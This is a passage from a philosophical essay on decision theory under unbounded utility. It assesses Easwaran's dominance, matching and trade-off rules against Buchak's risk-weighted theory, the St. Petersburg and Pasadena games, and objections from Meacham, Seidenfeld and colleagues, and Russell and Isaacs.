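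Suppose you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and gamble N pays the number of tosses (or 1 if heads never comes up). N pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{4}{16} + \cdots = 2.$$

Standard theory therefore ranks a sure 3 above N. Easwaran's theory leaves the two unranked, which follows from his definitions, although he doesn't point it out. A trade-off of size $d$ changes the payoff in any state by at most $d$, so a finite chain of trade-offs changes it by at most $D$, the sum of the sizes of its steps. For a sure 3 to be better than N, some chain would have to bring N below 3 in every state. But if the first head takes long enough to arrive, N pays more than $3 + D$, and so still pays more than 3 after the chain. Matching doesn't help, since any rearrangement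 of N has the same large payoffs. The theory doesn't rank N above a sure 3 either, because trade-offs leave N's expected utility at 2, and any act that pays more than 3 in every state has a higher one.

The theory doesn't rank N against a sure million either, because you can repeat the argument with any fixed amount in place of 3, however large. It does rank N above every sure amount less than 2, though it ranks no sure amount above N. For example, if you cap N's payoffs at 5 and subtract 0.01, you get a bounded act that N strictly dominates and that levels out to about 1.93, so you should prefer N to a sure 1.9. If a gamble's payoffs follow a bell curve, with no limit in either direction, the theory doesn't rank it against any sure amount.

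This is a serious gap, because part of the theory's appeal was that it could handle unbounded value. Easwaran can't reply that gambles like N don't exist, because his assumption about differences implies that there are outcomes of any finite value, and he counts every measurable function from states to outcomes as an act. He could allow infinite chains of trade-offs, but these can conflict with dominance unless they are restricted. His proof that the theory recovers expected utility covers only bounded acts on divisible states.

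### Where do the differences come from?

To use the trade-off rule, you have to know whether the step from 0 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 8. Decision theorists usually answer such questions by looking at preferences between gambles. Köbberling and Wakker, for example, infer the order of utility differences from the trade-offs that people accept between states. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, explains this with a coin toss. Suppose you are indifferent between these two gambles:

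- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- $0 on heads and $170 on tails

The extra $10 on heads then exactly makes up for the $20 you lose on tails. If an increase from $100 to $110 on heads would also make up for that loss, the two increases have equal value under this method.

But if this is what makes differences equal, then under Easwaran's rule, you should accept trade-offs because they match the ones you already accept, and preferences are again prior to utilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives the orthodox reason why only certain features of a utility scale are meaningful. Changing the zero and the unit never alters how expected utility ranks acts, but other changes generally do. That reason also presupposes the expected utility ranking, which Easwaran is trying to derive.

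Easwaran concedes much of this. He doesn't say what makes it true that an agent's values have this structure, and he allows that the question may lead back to a representation theorem. He hopes one of the other techniques in *Foundations of Measurement*, the 1971 treatise by David Krantz and colleagues, will help. You might, for instance, compare steps directly, without considering any gambles, and judge that moving from a shared room to a small flat matters more to you than moving from a small flat to a large one.

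Even if such a technique works, it is unclear why its units should govern choices under uncertainty. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, claims that for any kind of goodness we can identify before we have a theory of rational choice, it seems permissible to be cautious and take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 201 or nothing. He isn't discussing Easwaran, but the trade-off rule forbids this choice, because it makes the gamble equivalent to a sure 100.5. Wedgwood concludes that rational choice must maximise the expectation of a special kind of goodness, which he calls "choiceworthiness", made to fit the theory of choice. Easwaran can't easily say the same, since he wants values to be in place before the theory starts. This seems a harder problem for him than finding a way to measure differences.

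Easwaran lets an orthodox theorist fall back on a representation theorem for her probabilities. She could do the same for utilities and their differences, then use the trade-off rule to rank further acts. But a theorem that requires bounded utility contradicts Easwaran's assumption that any difference can be added to any outcome. A theorem restricted to acts with finitely many outcomes would avoid this conflict, but it already ranks those acts by expected utility, so she would learn nothing new about them from the trade-off rule.

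### Caution about risk

Some kinds of caution are consistent with the trade-off rule. Buchak imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Alice prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and the rule requires this preference because her second $50 is worth less to her than her first. Bob has the same preference, but he values the second $50 just as much as the first. He wants to be sure of getting something. The rule requires Bob to be indifferent, but Buchak thinks he is perfectly rational.

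A defender of expected utility might say that Bob must really value the second $50 less than the first. Buchak answers with a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would always turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If she does so only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining *any* amount of money, which is absurd.

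Maurice Allais devised the best-known example of such caution in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets it out using a randomly chosen number from 1 to 100. With Buchak's prizes, the four gambles are:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
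| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since the chances of winning are about the same and the prize is much bigger. But they also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes them millionaires for certain. No utilities fit both preferences, since the first requires $0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0)$ to be greater than $0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$ and the second requires it to be smaller. The trade-off rule also excludes this combination of preferences. Trade-offs add and subtract value state by state, so the payoff that both gambles in a pair share on the numbers 12 to 100 cancels out, and the two pairs differ only in that payoff.

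Savage thought people who have these preferences are making a mistake. Buchak thinks they may reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is. She gives each agent a risk function $r$ alongside her probabilities and utilities. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each better outcome, the gain in utility over the outcome just below it multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, unlikely improvements count for much less. An agent with this risk function who values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, and $0 at zero, has the Allais preferences. If $1 million has utility 1, L1 comes to 0.02 and L2 to 0.0121, while L3 comes to 0.9901 and L4 to 1.

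The same risk function shows how she would differ from Easwaran over the card gamble:

| Act | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value with $r(p) = p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (6, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.75 |
| (4, 2, 2, 0) | 2 | 1.25 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

For her, each trade-off is an improvement, and she prefers a sure 1 to the original gamble. Easwaran's argument can't persuade her otherwise, because she rejects its first step, that 3-or-nothing on a fair coin is equivalent to a sure 1.5. That step just applies the expected utility rule to the coin. Theorem 14 shows that anyone who accepts the rule for equal chances must also accept it for unequal ones, as long as the acts are bounded. This narrows the dispute to the rule for equal chances, but it doesn't give Bob a reason to adopt that rule. Easwaran says he isn't trying to fully justify one alternative over another.

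He suggests instead that a cautious agent could replace the rule. His evidence comes from comparing two axioms. Under the orthodox axiom, Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, if two improvements make up for the same loss in one gamble, they must make up for the same losses in every gamble. Buchak's axiom, Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, requires this only when the gambles rank the states in the same order. Suppose again that an extra $10 on heads makes up for lowering tails from $170 to $150, whether heads starts at $0 or at $100. Heads is the worse side in both cases. If tails pays only $70, raising heads from $100 to $110 improves the *better* side, and a cautious person might not accept a drop from $70 to $50 on tails in return. Changing this axiom, with some other adjustments, turns expected utility theory into Buchak's theory, so Easwaran suspects that a suitable change to trade-off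 equivalence would do the same for his theory. He doesn't specify the change or prove that it would work.

The new rule would have to change the rate of exchange as well as restrict trade-offs to acts that rank the states in the same order. The restriction alone would still make (8, 0, 0, 0) equivalent to a sure 2, because all four acts in the card example already share an order, with spades at least as good as hearts, hearts as diamonds, and diamonds as clubs. With $r(p) = p^2$, the best of four equally probable states gets a weight of 1/16, the next 3/16, then 5/16, and the worst 7/16. A loss of 7 units in the best state therefore balances a gain of 1 in the worst, as long as the order stays the same. The agent's attitude to risk would then have to be a third starting point for the theory, alongside her probabilities and values.

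Buchak's theory respects both dominance and matching, so these could stay as they are, and Easwaran is right that a cautious agent needn't start over. But he would need a new proof that trade-offs commute with dominance. His present proof takes a trade-off between two acts and applies it unchanged to a third, and if the third act ranks the states in a different order, the rate of exchange will also change.

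## Gambles with infinite or undefined expected utility

In the St. Petersburg game, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads and receive $2^n$ units of value if this takes $n$ tosses. The prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A second game, which Easwaran calls Leningrad and Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, calls Petrograd, gives one unit more for each outcome. It is obviously better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so the standard rule doesn't favour it.

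Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game uses the same coin but pays $(-1)^{n-1}\,2^n/n$. You win 2 if heads comes on the first toss, lose 2 if it comes on the second, win 8/3 on the third, lose 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

The terms sum to ln 2, or about 0.69, when added in this order. They sum to about 1.04 if you take two positive terms for every negative one, and you can get any other total by choosing a suitable order. Expected utility should not depend on the order in which we list the states, so the Pasadena game has no expected utility.

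### What the theory decides

Easwaran's rules give the obvious answers about the first two games. You should be indifferent between a St. Petersburg game on one coin and the same game on another, because you can match their states. You should prefer Leningrad to St. Petersburg even if the games use different coins, since Leningrad dominates a St. Petersburg game played on the same coin. By the same reasoning, you should prefer Pasadena plus one unit, which Nover and Hájek call the Altadena game, to Pasadena.

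Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 that we compare two acts by the expected *difference* between their payoffs, state by state. When both games use the same coin, Leningrad pays exactly 1 more than St. Petersburg in every state, so the expected difference is 1. But as Meacham points out, this works only if the games' payoffs correspond in each state. If each game uses its own coin, one will pay far more than the other in some states and far less in others. The expected gains and losses are then both infinite, so the expected difference is undefined unless we match the states first.

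Trade-offs settle further cases, such as playing St. Petersburg with a side bet on another coin, where you gain 3 on heads and lose 1 on tails. If you move 1.5 units from heads to tails, you get the St. Petersburg prize plus 1.5 on heads or plus 0.5 on tails. Both are better than the prize alone, so you should want the side bet.

St. Petersburg also beats every sure amount. To compare it with a sure 3, you can move value from the third and fourth states to the first:

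| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| After the trade-offs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The payoff falls by 4 units in the third state and by 8 in the fourth. Weighted by probability, each loss is 1/2, so together they offset a gain of 2 units in the first state. This requires dividing the first state into smaller pieces, for example by the results of further tosses. The new act yields more than 3 in every state that has positive probability. Exceeding a larger sure amount requires reducing the payoffs in more states, but always finitely many.

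Preferring a game to every finite amount may seem odd when all its prizes are finite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, conclude that no outcome could be exactly as good as the game. Every finite amount is worse than the game, and anything better than every finite amount is better than the game, because the game is certain to pay less than that. They add that this is still true if we allow infinite utilities. Easwaran only wants to order acts, so he doesn't have to assign the game a number.

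### Pasadena and principal values

Easwaran acknowledges that his theory can't rank Pasadena against any sure amount. Finite chains of trade-offs can't bring the payoffs within bounds, just as they can't when a sure 3 is compared with gamble N, which pays the number of tosses. Pasadena's payoffs are unlimited in both directions, so some will always be above the sure amount and others below it.

Meacham describes another way to value such games, which Easwaran proposed in a separate 2014 paper. You ignore all payoffs beyond some limit in either direction, calculate the expected utility of the rest, and then raise the limit. If the results approach a single number, that is the game's principal value. With a limit of 2.5, only the first two payoffs of the Pasadena game count, giving 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A limit of 3 gives 0.83, a limit of 5 gives 0.58, and the results approach ln 2. Raising the limit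 adds payoffs in order of size, so the order in which you list them doesn't affect the result.

This method needs a restriction. Suppose another coin decides whether you win or lose the St. Petersburg prize. The wins and losses balance, so the principal value is 0. If you add one unit to every payoff, the value should rise to 1. But a limit of 1,024 then includes the loss of 1,023 and excludes the win of 1,025, so the result is about 0.5. The same happens at arbitrarily high limits. Easwaran therefore relies on principal values only when adding a constant to the payoffs adds the same constant to the value, a condition the Pasadena game meets.

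According to Meacham, Easwaran is agnostic about whether we should adopt principal values, because he lacks a principled argument for them. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* he says only that a related method from 2008 might be combined with his rules. The Pasadena game could then be ranked against a sure amount, but he would first have to show that the indifferences this method adds are compatible with the preferences his rules already give.

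### Why the number of trade-offs must be finite

Suppose you have 1 unit for certain and bet it, double or nothing, on a fair coin. This is a trade-off, since you move 1 unit from tails to heads. If you win, you bet the 2 units the same way, then the 4, and so on without end. Every bet is fair, but you end up with nothing unless the coin lands heads forever, which has probability zero. So if infinitely many trade-offs were allowed, you would have to be indifferent between 1 unit and nothing. Meacham credits Easwaran with help on this example.

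The St. Petersburg game leads to a similar problem with just one bet. After playing the game, you toss another coin to double your prize or lose it. This bet is fair in each state of the original game, but there are infinitely many states. You now get nothing with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. These are the odds of the original game, except that you get 0 instead of 2, so Easwaran's theory ranks the original game higher. If you match the states with equal prizes, then move 1 unit of the original game's payoff from the half where it pays 2 to the other half, the original game is better in every state.

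But we saw that limiting trade-offs to finite chains leaves a sure 3 and gamble N unranked. A natural compromise, which Easwaran doesn't consider, is to allow an infinite series of trade-offs when the total value moved is finite, counting each move as its amount times its probability. Each double-or-nothing bet on the sure unit moves 1/2, as does the bet in each state of St. Petersburg, so both totals are infinite and the compromise excludes both series. Turning N into a sure 2 moves only 1/2 in total, from the states where N pays more than 2 to the state where it pays 1, so the compromise would correctly rank a sure 3 above N.

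The proof of Theorem 13, which shows that trade-offs can't conflict with dominance and matching, still works under this rule if the payoff in each state converges. If the total value moved is $M$, the payoffs of the first and last acts differ by at most $2M$ on average, since each transfer changes the payoffs both where the value leaves and where it arrives. The integral that the proof uses to compare the two acts is therefore finite, even if both acts have infinite expected utility. Each trade-off contributes zero to this integral, and because the sizes of the changes have a finite sum, so does the whole series. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The new series also commute with dominance, because you can make the same changes to any other act with the same states.

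This seems a better rule than Easwaran's own. If states are divisible, it should let the theory recover expected utility for every act whose expected utility is finite, not just for bounded acts. It doesn't help with the Pasadena game, where you would have to move an infinite amount of value to make up for the losses.

### Meacham's alternative

Meacham's theory covers the same cases by a different method. He arranges each act's payoffs from worst to best along a line of length 1, where each payoff takes up a length equal to its probability. He then subtracts the second act's payoff from the first's at every point and adds up the differences. If the total is positive, the first act is better. The ranking doesn't depend on which states produce the payoffs, so Leningrad ranks above St. Petersburg whichever coins they use.

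Easwaran's theory doesn't always agree with this preliminary version, although Meacham remarks in a note that its verdicts seem "very similar to, and perhaps identical to" those of the preliminary version. If you compare a sure 3 with N, the differences are 2 over half the line, 1 over a quarter, 0 over an eighth, −1 over a sixteenth and so on. Weighted by length, they add up to 1, so Meacham's version requires you to take the sure 3, while Easwaran's theory leaves the choice open.

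With the finite-total rule, the two theories would apparently agree whenever the states are fine enough to match. If Meacham's sum is positive, you can match the states so that both acts run from worst to best, then move a finite amount of value to make the first act better in every state. Conversely, if trade-offs with a finite total make the first act dominant, Meacham's sum must be positive, because dominance makes it positive and the trade-offs don't change it.

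Meacham's final theory goes further by applying principal values to the differences between acts, so it ranks the Pasadena game above doing nothing. It also covers some cases where the result stays above zero without converging to a single number.

### Two games whose average beats both

Both theories treat acts as equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued in 2009 that this can't be right if utility is unbounded. The table below is based on Meacham's simplified version of their example, with the prizes doubled to match Easwaran's. W is the St. Petersburg game. X1 and X2 also depend on an extra coin.

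| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | $2^{-n}$ |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | $2^n$ |
| X1 if the extra coin lands heads | 4 | 8 | 16 | $2^{n+1}$ |
| X1 if it lands tails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 if it lands heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 if it lands tails | 4 | 8 | 16 | $2^{n+1}$ |
| X1 + X2 either way | 6 | 10 | 18 | $2^{n+1}+2$ |

X1, X2 and W each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so you should be indifferent between all three. But X1 + X2 = 2W + 2 in every state, so the average of X1 and X2 is W + 1, the Leningrad game, which is better than either X1 or X2.

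To get a contradiction from this, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane need the further premise that if you are indifferent between two acts, you must also be indifferent between their difference and getting nothing. Then X1 − W and W − X2 would each be exactly as good as getting nothing, and so as good as each other. But X1 − W is better than W − X2 by 2 units in every state.

Easwaran's theory doesn't include that premise. The payoffs of X1 − W are symmetrical around 1, but its gains and losses are unlimited, so no finite chain of trade-offs makes it equivalent to getting nothing. The theory doesn't rank X1 − W or W − X2 against getting nothing. If we used "indifferent" to mean only that neither act is preferred, the premise would hold in this case, but we couldn't infer that X1 − W and W − X2 are equally good. Meacham rejects the argument at this point. In the example of the two careers, too,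 a missing preference didn't amount to indifference.

Suppose you own X1 and X2, and a dealer offers to swap each of them for a copy of the same ticket, W. Each swap looks fair by itself, but the two together leave you 2 units worse off for certain. Easwaran can reply that you shouldn't judge the swaps separately. While you hold X2, your first choice is between X1 + X2 and W + X2, which his theory doesn't rank. It does rank X1 + X2 above 2W, so it rules out accepting both swaps as a package. But it is still uncomfortable that indifference between two tickets may not survive once you own a third, since in finite cases it always does.

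Meacham thinks we should accept such results. If you care only about money, only your chances of getting each amount seem relevant. To prefer one of two gambles with the same odds, you would have to care about something else, such as which coin produced the prize. Meacham adds that we learned the principles we have to give up from finite cases, for example that the average of two gambles is never better than both. Critics can reply that we also learned to be indifferent between gambles with the same odds from finite cases. But they can't keep all the finite principles either, since endless double-or-nothing bets turn a sure 1 into nothing. I think Meacham's argument is stronger, although it shows only that giving up these principles is tolerable.

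### Finding out what a ticket is worth

Russell and Isaacs raise a different problem. Lin owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers to swap it for ticket B, for a St. Petersburg game with another coin, and to add $100. The trip costs $50, so Lin would end up with B plus $50, which is better than A. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid only $16. Since A is worth more to her than any finite sum, she no longer wants the swap, and she goes home with A and $50 less. She could have predicted this, because she would have refused the swap whatever B had paid.

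Lin violates the countable sure-thing principle. Suppose a set of possibilities covers every case, and each has positive probability. Under the principle, if A is at least as good as B given each possibility, and better given at least one, then A is better than B. Savage's sure-thing principle is the version for finitely many possibilities. Lin prefers A given any result of B, and prefers B given any result of A, so to satisfy the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

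Russell and Isaacs mention Easwaran's paper only in a list of alternative decision theories, but the objection applies to it. His rules require every preference that causes Lin's problem. Russell and Isaacs assume that preferences are complete, meaning that any two acts can be ranked or are equally good, and Easwaran doesn't. This difference doesn't answer the objection, because his theory settles every comparison that Lin makes.

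The countable principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. Easwaran assumes that you can add any difference to any outcome, which produces such a sequence (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). He would therefore have to give up either the principle or unbounded value.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting Savage's principle support the countable principle equally well. People who violate either may follow plans that are sure to turn out worse than another available plan, or pay to avoid information. The argument is most troubling for those who defend expected utility by appealing to such reasons. Easwaran instead derives expected utility from dominance and trade-offs, so he can reject the countable principle without undermining his own argument. He still has to accept that Lin's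 choices are rational, which is hard to believe because Lin pays $50 for nothing.

Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to think either. They discuss Methuselah, an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. However small the chance of extra life, he would prefer it to a certain dollar if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem fine, but they lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

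### Do such gambles matter?

Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023) also keeps unbounded value and tries to preserve as much orthodox decision theory as possible. Goodsell thinks proposals like Colyvan's and Meacham's may well be true but aren't plausible as basic assumptions, and looks for simpler axioms that might support them. Dominance, matching and trade-offs are closer to what Goodsell wants, since each is a simple claim about which acts are better or equally good.

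Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our real choices may resemble the Pasadena game. If life spreads through space in isolated clusters that multiply and die out, the total value of the future could be enormously positive or negative, and the probabilities of more extreme values shrink too slowly for an expected value to exist. For someone who ranks options by their total expected value, any real chance of such a future makes every option's expected value undefined. Wilkinson argues that many existing extensions of expected value theory can't compare the options we would then face, and defends a stronger one.

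Easwaran's rules avoid part of this problem. Suppose two acts both carry a one-in-a-million risk of the same Pasadena game, and otherwise one pays 5 and the other 4. Neither has an expected utility, but the Pasadena payoffs cancel, and a small trade-off makes the first act better in every state. If only one act carries the risk, the Pasadena payoffs don't cancel. The theory would not rank 1 unit for certain against 100 units with a one-in-a-million chance of having to play Pasadena instead.
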